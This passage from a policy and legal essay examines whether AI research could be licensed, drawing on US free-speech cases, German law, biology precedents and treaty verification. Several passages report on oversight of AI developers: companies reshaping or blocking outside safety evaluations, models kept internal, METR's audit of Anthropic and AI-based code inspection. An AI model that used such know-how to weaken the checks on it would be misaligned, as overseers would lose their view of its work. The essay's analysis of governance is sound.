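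Access to Restricted Data normally requires a security clearance, and usually only US citizens can get one. Many researchers at American AI companies are citizens of other countries. If the law classified their work, their employers might have to remove them from it, even though they would already know the secret.

The government also has fewer ways to take back a leaked secret. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to change an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and burn 3,000 copies already printed. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted Top Secret documents in an online chat group, and they spread to other sites before the FBI arrested him. Mark and Scher cite his case as a warning about secrecy in the internet age. A country helped by Morland's article would still have needed reactors, uranium and years of engineering. Someone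 who obtained a leaked algorithm that could produce AGI on a few chips would face no such delay.

### Secret research can continue

Classification would leave the government free to pursue the research itself. President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, scientists found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in 1952, all under strict secrecy. In the 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission had considered the project too secret to discuss even with its own military liaison committee, so secrecy kept the plans from some officials who should have been able to question them.

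This matters because people support classification for different reasons. Mark and Scher want it to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors, but they also argue that it would help the United States stay ahead of rival countries. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would have a strong reason to let cleared researchers develop an efficient learning algorithm as fast as they could. Outside safety researchers could not then study the algorithm or warn the public about it. This could be worse than open research for people who fear that any group, including their own government, might build ASI.

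A research licence could use secrecy more narrowly, by barring a team that reports a large efficiency gain from publishing anything until the regulator replies. The researchers would accept this condition before starting work, as people with security clearances do. But it would bind only licence holders and their staff, not an outsider like Morland who worked out the same method from published papers.

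## Whether courts would allow research licensing

The *Progressive* case ended before the courts could settle whether the US government may stop private people from publishing a dangerous discovery. Licensing AI research would raise that question again, along with some easier ones. The main obstacle would be the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". How far it protects the three researchers at the start-up depends on whether the government regulates their experiments, their publications or their profession.

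### Experiments and speech

Running an experiment is conduct, which governments routinely regulate in laboratories, while publishing a paper or source code (the human-readable text of a program) is speech. A law about conduct can also restrict speech incidentally. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court gave the example of a ban on outdoor fires, which would stop protesters from burning a flag. Such a ban is usually lawful because its purpose is unrelated to the protesters' message.

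The government could defend a licence for training runs above 10^22 FLOP in the same way, by arguing that a run of that size might itself produce a dangerous system. That argument would hardly apply to the start-up's successful run, which used a thousandth as much compute and endangered nobody. The government would be stopping that run because of what people could learn from it, and the Court also said in *Sorrell* that both creating and spreading information are speech. The Supreme Court has never decided how far this protects scientific experiments. But a licence would probably be harder to defend for small experiments, where its supporters need it most.

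### Two kinds of prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as a court order against a newspaper article, from an administrative one, which requires people to get a permit before they speak.

Courts presume that classic prior restraints are unconstitutional. The usual test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which would allow a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher expect a system for classifying AI research to lead to such bans, because classification does not prevent publication unless the government enforces it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, but the government still had to ask the courts to block their publication.

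The start-up's learning rule would probably not meet this test. Its inventors do not know whether it works in large models, so nobody could say that publication would surely cause damage. Damage would also require someone else to build and misuse a system based on the rule. The government could cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems can do harm, but not that this rule would produce a harmful one. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for banning publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

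The test for a permit system is looser. The system must have clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify each refusal. These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. They may not be enough if officials base their decisions on what someone wants to say. A court would then normally apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Rules that ignore content need only be substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important, so Mark and Scher think preventing an AI catastrophe would probably qualify.

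They also argue that preventing a future harm can be a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, although the government had not shown that the groups were about to attack the United States. The ban covered teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully. But the ban applied to people who worked with particular organisations, and left them free to write about those groups independently. A paper posted for everyone to read looks more like the independent writing.

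### What remains of Bernstein and Junger

The closest precedents concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle in the 1990s and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and a federal district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

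The Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion in *Bernstein* has no force as precedent, though lawyers still quote it, because the court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Mark and Scher mistakenly write that *Bernstein* is not binding because the government withdrew the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules the following January, the larger panel never ruled, and the district court dismissed the case in 2003. The earlier district court opinions remain, but other courts are free to ignore them.

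*Junger v. Daley* is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he needed a licence to post most of them, but not to export a printed textbook chapter that contained source code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said courts should consider what the code can do when judging the government's reasons for regulating it. Because the rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing system was lawful. Their ruling on source code still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

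Later courts have often let the government restrict software without deciding whether it is speech. Mark and Scher's examples include tools for breaking copy protection, nuclear simulation software and files for making guns on 3D printers. In these cases the government could argue that it was regulating what the software did. That argument would be harder to make about a paper that gives the learning rule as an equation, because the equation does nothing until someone turns it into a program.

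### Why algorithms may have more protection than weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*. But the ruling concerned only source code, so the comparison has less support than they suggest.

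They also compare AI software to the plans for a skyscraper. The plans convey ideas between architects and builders, yet a city can still regulate the fire exits. Critics could reply that a language model's working parts cannot be separated from the text it produces. A company's private algorithm might get less protection than an academic's, since *Bernstein* concerned academic research.

If this distinction holds, it helps laws that regulate finished models much more than it helps a research licence. The start-up's discovery may fit into a few lines of mathematics, and courts have good reason to protect a scientist who wants to explain it to other scientists.

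### Licensed researchers after Chiles

Governments have often argued that they can control what licensed professionals say as part of their work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine justices rejected a version of this argument. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado replied that it was regulating treatment, which it considered conduct rather than speech.

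Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Chiles only spoke with her clients, and that calling her speech a treatment did not turn it into conduct. The majority held that the lower courts should have reviewed the law much more strictly because it let her express one view but not the opposite one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the state was regulating medical care and restricted speech only incidentally.

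Most of Sharma's scheme for licensing AI engineers would probably survive this ruling. Gorsuch observed that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, and a state could still require AI engineers to complete training and pass an examination. He also distinguished malpractice suits, in which the client must prove an injury. Sharma's malpractice rules are therefore safer than a licence condition that forbids engineers from discussing certain algorithms.

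Unlike Colorado's law, a ban on publishing efficiency gains would be neutral between viewpoints, because it would apply to researchers whatever they thought about AGI. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law based on subject matter would raise a harder question. But she was discussing health care, and the majority repeated the general rule that restrictions based on subject matter face strict scrutiny.

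Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* criticises *Chiles* for sharply reducing the power of governments and professions to limit what practitioners say. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the ruling to affect other disputes about medical practice. Law360's *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened* reports that a federal judge has already partly revived a therapist's challenge to Washington State's ban on conversion therapy. No later Supreme Court ruling seems to have changed the legal position. An October abstract by the law professor Nancy Marcus, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Marcus on Healthcare Speech After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), still treats *Chiles* as the culmination of the Court's cases on professional speech.

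### Authority, clear rules and fair hearings

Courts could also strike down a research licence for reasons unrelated to speech. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of unclear laws. No agency has clear permission from Congress to license AI research. Mark and Scher doubt that the president could use the Defense Production Act instead, because Congress passed it to help the government obtain critical supplies, not to restrict research.

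Congress would also have to give the agency a standard to guide its decisions, though courts rarely find that a law lacks one. Even the application form could cause delay, because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. According to Mark and Scher, that approval can take more than six months.

Courts can strike down a law as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. They require more precision when the law restricts speech or carries a prison sentence. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would probably be clear enough. A ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence would be much more likely to be struck down, especially with a 20-year maximum sentence.

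Applicants would also have some right to a fair procedure, which generally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Someone who already holds a licence has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether an uninsured driver might be liable for an accident before suspending his licence. In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing, as they do when they seize diseased food. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, so that a developer does not gain a permanent entitlement.

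Secrecy would make fair hearings difficult. Suppose the regulator refused the start-up's application because its idea resembled a classified method. Explaining the refusal would reveal that the idea was promising, but the team could hardly contest a refusal without an explanation. Lawyers with security clearances would face the same limits as the magazine's lawyers in the *Progressive* case.

### Three rules compared

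The table assumes that Congress has passed a clear law with fair procedures. Its outcomes are predictions, because no court has ruled on any of these rules for AI.

| Rule | What a court would examine | Main weakness | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to run experiments | Whether the law targets conduct or the knowledge it produces | Small experiments are dangerous only because of what people learn | Probably lawful for large runs, doubtful for small ones |
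| Ban on publishing an efficiency result | Whether publication would surely cause direct and immediate damage | Uncertain and indirect harm | Probably unlawful |
| Condition on federal research money | Whether the condition stays within the funded project | Limits on what researchers publish | Probably lawful if it covers only the funded work |

The funding condition is the most likely to survive, because the government does not have to pay for research it considers dangerous. The Supreme Court also accepts vaguer standards for grants than for criminal laws. But in 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the work the government was paying for. The government could therefore forbid scientists to test new learning rules with federal grants, but could not easily use those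 grants to stop them from publishing work funded in other ways.

Courts might also strike down restrictions on publishing the funded work. Stanford University objected to a federal contract for artificial heart research that let officials block the release of preliminary results, and in 1991 a district court held the restriction unconstitutional. Neither a funding condition nor a review board that acts through grants would bind a privately funded start-up.

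A publication ban might survive if the government had strong evidence about a particular algorithm, such as a supervised test in which the algorithm produced a dangerous system on one computer. Regulators could also try to make applicants promise not to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer, but he had made it in return for a job that gave him access to secrets. Researchers who needed a licence to test their own ideas on their own computers would have a good argument that they had received nothing in return.

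### Freedom of research in Germany

Germany protects research more explicitly. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, states that science, research and teaching are free. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court defined science as any serious, systematic attempt to find the truth. The protection covers choosing a question and a method as well as publishing the result. A German court would therefore probably treat a licence requirement for even a small experiment as an interference with research, and would not need to decide whether the experiment was speech.

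The article lets parliament limit research only to protect other constitutional values, such as human dignity, life and health, or the environment, and the limits must be proportionate. Under these conditions, parliament has regulated research quite strictly. It bans research that destroys human embryos, and since 2002 scientists have needed official approval to import and use human embryonic stem cells.

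The most useful ruling for supporters of an AI licence is the German Constitutional Court's 2010 decision to uphold the country's law on genetic engineering. The state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged parts of the law, including a public register of sites growing genetically modified crops and strict rules on liability. The Court accepted that these rules interfered with research, but held that parliament could take precautions while scientists were still uncertain about the long-term effects. A German government could make a similar case for a licence on learning algorithms, which would be easier than meeting the American test for a classic prior restraint.

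German officials still have to justify each refusal. In 2008 the authorities in Bremen refused to renew a neuroscientist's permission to experiment on macaques. He sued, and a higher court ruled in his favour in 2012. The authorities tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court turned them down in 2014.

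## Funders, employers and publishers as enforcers

American courts would probably accept conditions on research funding more readily than a ban on experiments or papers. Such conditions also need little policing, because a funder can refuse a grant, a university can close a laboratory and a journal can reject a paper, and most scientists depend on at least one of these institutions. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin to restrict AI research by focusing on its funding and publication. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so pushing dangerous work outside accepted norms would probably have a large effect.

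### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that the resulting microbes might cause disease, and in 1974 a small group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to replace this moratorium with rules on containment. They also agreed to put off some especially dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA that contains toxin genes. A committee at NIH, which funds medical research, then wrote guidelines that the agency issued in 1976.

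The guidelines were not law, but researchers followed them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the committee, considers why in his foreword to the memoirs of Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time. His first reason is that most of the money for this research was federal, so anyone who ignored the guidelines could lose it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorisation. Although the patients were abroad, NIH penalised him through his existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years.

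The grants also gave NIH influence over work it did not pay for. A university that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever funds it. A local committee that includes outsiders reviews the experiments.

Companies without federal grants were free to ignore the guidelines. Some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted proposals voluntarily, and the NIH committee had to decide whether to meet in private to protect their trade secrets. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, later rules from the drug and environmental regulators brought the private sector into compliance.

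Walters thinks the episode delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. That would be a long delay in AI, where efficiency improves quickly. He criticises the 1976 guidelines mainly for having no clear revision procedure, which made any proposal to relax them look like a violation. The director spent at least half his time on the subject from 1976 to 1978.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Regulation of Science* that the history of the guidelines shows scientists can regulate themselves. Scher and colleagues also cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research bans voluntarily. But a powerful funder backed the biologists, and they expected the restrictions to loosen as evidence came in. Fredrickson observes that the Asilomar rules also held back the experiments that could have measured the risk. A ban on testing learning algorithms would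 have the same drawback, and nobody would know when it was safe to lift.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The US government used its grants more bluntly in October 2014. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), officials stopped work under existing federal contracts but relied on a voluntary pause for existing grants. They also encouraged researchers with other sources of money to pause, BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported.

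NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their experiments. The pause eventually covered 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

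Officials had planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017) quotes NIH director Francis Collins as saying that the other 11 projects were "probably obsolete" by then. So the pause probably ended about half of the projects it affected, without any prosecutions.

The pause in gain-of-function funding did not end the researchers' interest in the subject. HHS describes two projects in which the money went to other work within the same award. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his team had spent the pause looking for mutations that help bird flu adapt to mammals, using a system without live virus, and now planned to test those mutations in the virus itself. The pause had also exempted computer modelling.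 An AI researcher who lost a grant to test new learning rules could likewise continue the mathematics, and would need only a rented chip to resume the tests.

### Private money

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the moratorium should also cover privately funded experiments. Exempting privately funded work would leave a far larger gap in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. Quartz, citing the same report, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

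The count of models understates what grant conditions could achieve, because it measures only who trains influential systems. University researchers still write most AI papers, so a condition on grants would apply to many people who might think of a better learning algorithm, but to almost nobody who could test it at large scale. The condition would be most useful if academic neuroscientists made the discovery, since many of them depend on public money.

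The three researchers at the start-up get their money from investors instead. The MIRI draft would forbid governments to fund banned research, and a national law could forbid investors to fund it too. Investors would then have a reason to ask what the company was studying. But few could judge a learning rule themselves, so they would mostly have to trust the founders' description of it.

A public funder's influence can shrink as private spending grows. Between 1986 and 1995, US federal spending on health research roughly doubled to $13.4 billion, while industry spending tripled to $18.6 billion. Walters therefore asks whether a committee attached to a public funder still has a role once private spending is larger. The same question applies to AI, where private spending is already much larger than public spending.

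### Employers and their secrets

An employer can control work that no public funder pays for. It decides which experiments get computing time, who sees the results and whether a paper can be published. A licensing law could make the employer responsible for these decisions and require an internal committee like those that review recombinant DNA experiments.

Stanford University has tried a mild version of this for AI. Applicants to one of its grant programmes had to describe how their projects might harm society, and a panel had to be satisfied before the university released the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a follow-up survey, 58% of the researchers who replied said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to do it again. Replying was voluntary, and the people who ran the scheme also ran the survey. The panel was also helping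 researchers improve their projects, and they might have felt differently about one that could ban the work.

AI companies have developed much stronger controls to protect their profits. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

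DeepMind also restricts what its staff can do after they leave. Some have to stay out of the industry for months, and some senior researchers take a year of paid leave before they can join a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Such contracts delay the spread of ideas that staff remember, which controls on documents cannot do.

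A six-month embargo gives the company a modest lead over outsiders who rely on published work. If the best methods improve threefold a year, the company would be about 1.7 times as efficient as they are, and if the methods improve tenfold, about 3.2 times. Many companies never release the details. Stanford HAI found that developers had withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four.

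Commercial secrecy keeps methods away from small teams, which is part of what supporters of licensing want, but the company that developed them goes on using them. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released. Their staff have been debating whether to keep new models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training them. Keeping models internal would limit misuse by outsiders but would not stop a company from using a secret algorithm to build ASI.

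Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. According to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic account of the Financial Times story, DeepMind blocked a paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than a rival's. In October 2026 РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to review what independent evaluators publish about their models. OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, although the evaluators said their main conclusions remained. A regulator that relied on companies to keep secrets would need its own right to see everything.

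Licensing would also need employees who are free to report violations. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports. It would also require governments to forbid retaliation, protect the whistleblower's identity, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections suit a company with hundreds of researchers, any of whom might have made the report. At a three-person start-up, the other two would know at once who had made it. All three might also own shares that would become worthless if the regulator banned their discovery.

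### The H5N1 papers

Journals decide what to publish after a discovery has been made. Their best-known attempt to hold back dangerous results began in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Kawaoka led one team, and Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, led the other. They submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes the year-long halt to H5N1 research that followed.

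That December a US government advisory board recommended that both journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not compel them, but the journals held the papers while officials discussed what to do. Qualified scientists and health officials were supposed to get the full versions, but the government never found a workable way to decide who qualified and to send them the details.

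In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, so national law constrained him more than the American board's advice did.

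The journals gained about six months for public debate, but they could not take back what Fouchier had already told a conference in Malta or the drafts that reviewers and colleagues had read. Five years later Michael Osterholm, who had served on the advisory board, complained to CIDRAP that officials had still not settled which details should be public, which should go only to people who needed them, and which should be classified.

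### How often journals refuse

Editors very rarely reject a paper for security reasons. In 2002, the American Society for Microbiology's journals received roughly 14,000 manuscripts, gave extra scrutiny to about 300 on select agents, and referred two to the society's publications board. In a 2011 survey of biomedical journals by David Resnik and colleagues, fewer than 8% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. About 6% of the editors had dealt with a paper on dual-use research in the previous five years.

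These figures leave out papers that authors softened or never submitted, so they understate the effect of journals' policies. They still suggest that editors stop very little. An editor sees a finished paper, usually from a scientist who has already spent years on the work and told colleagues about it.

Withholding a detail can be worthwhile if it gives others time to prepare a defence. In 2013 Californian scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and left its genetic sequence out of their papers because no treatment seemed to exist. They released the sequence after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. A learning algorithm that runs on a few chips has no equivalent of an antitoxin, so a delay would help only if governments used the time to find the chips or agree on a response.

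### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptographers tried an arrangement closer to what an AI regulator might want. After the disputed secrecy orders of 1978, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise with universities. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which authors were free to ignore. George Davida, a group member who had received one of the secrecy orders for his cipher device, dissented.

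Some researchers took part, and the NSA seems to have objected to only a few papers. Because the arrangement was voluntary, it avoided a court fight over prior restraint, but it also depended on the cooperation of everyone who had a copy of a paper.

In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast methods of encryption in software. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox complied. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner. He posted it on an internet discussion group that thousands of sites carried, so the paper became public even though Merkle, Xerox and the government had all kept to the arrangement.

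### AI conferences, preprints and code

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have started to consider harm but hardly consider efficiency. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. It rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, out of more than 9,000 submissions. Its later checklist also covers safeguards for releasing models and data that people could easily misuse.

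Under the guidance for that checklist, authors need not discuss how a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks might speed up the making of deepfakes. The organisers want authors to discuss direct routes to harm, and a general method is only an indirect one. The start-up's learning rule is such a method. A conference that wanted to help enforce a research licence would have to reverse its approach and treat generality as a reason for concern.

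Most authors post a preprint on arXiv without waiting for a conference. arXiv is a free server whose moderators mainly check that a paper is scholarly and in the right category. The paper usually appears within a day or two, and earlier versions remain available even if the authors later withdraw it. Screening for risk before posting is possible, since the biology server bioRxiv already screens papers for biosecurity risks. Servers can also change their rules quickly. In late 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey and opinion papers that had not passed peer review. However, moderators would find it harder to recognise an important algorithm than a survey.

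Code is even harder to screen. Stanford HAI reports 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing programs. Anyone can add another without review. The site can remove a program after a complaint, but not the copies that users have downloaded.

A journal or conference can still deny the author credit. This matters most when progress is steady and thousands of researchers find, trust and build on each other's small improvements. If the main conferences, preprint servers and code sites all refused efficiency work, those researchers would have to search obscure websites and test more claims themselves. A method that trained a powerful model on one computer would not need these venues, because anyone could run the code and see that it worked.

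### Whether most researchers would obey

| Lever | Who comes under it | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | Publicly funded scientists, mostly at universities | Before the work, but slowly for existing grants | Useful projects lapse |
| Employers' committees and contracts | Staff of organisations that comply | Before, during and after the work | Less outside scrutiny |
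| Journals and conferences | Authors who want formal credit | Weeks or months after the discovery | Delays to harmless papers |
| Preprint servers and code sites | Anyone who uses the main sites | Hours or days after posting, or before it if they screen | A very large number of false alarms |

The biological cases support the claim by Scher and colleagues that most researchers will go along with restrictions. Flu researchers halted their H5N1 work for a year though no law required it, and in 2014 researchers with existing grants were only asked to pause. But these were small communities that shared a fear of accidents and expected to resume. AI researchers compete to make training more efficient, and companies pay them very well for it. A government would have to change that norm before it could rely on researchers to restrain themselves. The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that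 some researchers are already willing to stop.

A research ban can delay a breakthrough without stopping everyone, although critics sometimes reply that a single defector is enough to defeat it. Suppose 1,000 people are equally likely to find a breakthrough and would together take two years on average. If 95% of them stop, the remaining 50 would take an average of 40 years. This estimate overstates the delay, because the people who carry on would probably include those who feel closest to success, and they might recruit others or use AI agents to replace the missing researchers.

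Funding and publication were good places to start in biology, where the government paid for most of the work and journals controlled much of the credit. In AI, a government would probably achieve more by starting with employers, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and those companies already control who sees their methods. Grant conditions could then cover universities at little extra cost. A start-up with no grant and no employees except its three inventors can publish on its own website, so a rule would bind it only if the inventors chose to obey or expected to be caught.

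## How unlicensed research would be detected and punished

Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out how governments would look for violations of the research limits in Article VIII. A national licensing authority would need many of the same powers even without a treaty.

### Contact, interviews and auditors

Under Article IX, an agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the restricted areas and tell them where the limits are. It would also penalise violations and run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. Regular contact helps researchers, and officials who know a laboratory are also more likely to notice when its work changes.

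Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to investigate its own citizens, so both would take part in the checks. Their officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now do related work. The treaty's Research Controls division could monitor where these people work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as a former AI laboratory that now only sells existing products. A Chinese official might question a researcher in California, perhaps with an American official present to prevent misconduct. The US Constitution would let the researcher refuse to give self-incriminating answers.

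Most of these powers have precedents. International nuclear inspectors may interview operators when looking for undeclared material, and the NRC stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The model for employment monitoring is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A ban on efficiency research would also put many specialists out of work, and matching their AI company salaries would cost much more than supporting the Soviet scientists did.

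Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised a voluntary version of embedded auditing. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that outside evaluators will get access to systems and data comparable to what employees have. An earlier, separate study gives some idea of what they could learn. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

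METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access therefore let outsiders reach a different judgement from the company's. A government auditor would need the right to report redacted material to the regulator, even if the public never saw it.

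Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods that could support a licensing regime. For known companies, he prefers automated methods. An AI system could read all of a company's research code and report to inspectors only whether it contained a prohibited kind of training algorithm, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. A cheaper method has at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no restricted research is under way, much as American chief executives certify their company's accounts. Scher expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

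### Checking the methods used in training

Inspectors could also detect unlicensed research when someone used the results. The MIRI draft would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

Scher considers this check especially valuable. A group that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to turn it into a powerful model, and under the treaty most large clusters would be open to inspection. If the three researchers at the start-up applied to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, an inspector could see that the model's connections changed according to an unknown rule and ask where the rule came from.

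The check would miss a learning rule that needed less than 10^22 FLOP, and it applies only to clusters the inspectors know about.

### Counting the people to watch

An agency that wanted to keep in touch with every relevant researcher would first need a list of them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched public sources in 2017 for projects trying to build AGI and found 45 in 30 countries. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 in 37 countries. A handful of officials could have contacted all of them. But both surveys predate ChatGPT and the many companies founded since, and they would have missed any project that left no public trace.

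Scher and colleagues instead counted the contributors named in publications on six leading models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, and got a total of 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough information to count their staff. The people critical to frontier development may number only in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

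These figures are rough. Three months earlier, Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) had put the technical staff of the top companies at 1,000 to 2,000. The table also estimates how many officials an agency would need for each count, assuming that each person is interviewed once a year, an interview takes two working days of staff time, and an official works 220 days a year.

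| Group | Estimated size | Basis of the estimate | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | Named contributors, rounded up | 45 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance | 640 |
| Staff of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies | 9,100 |
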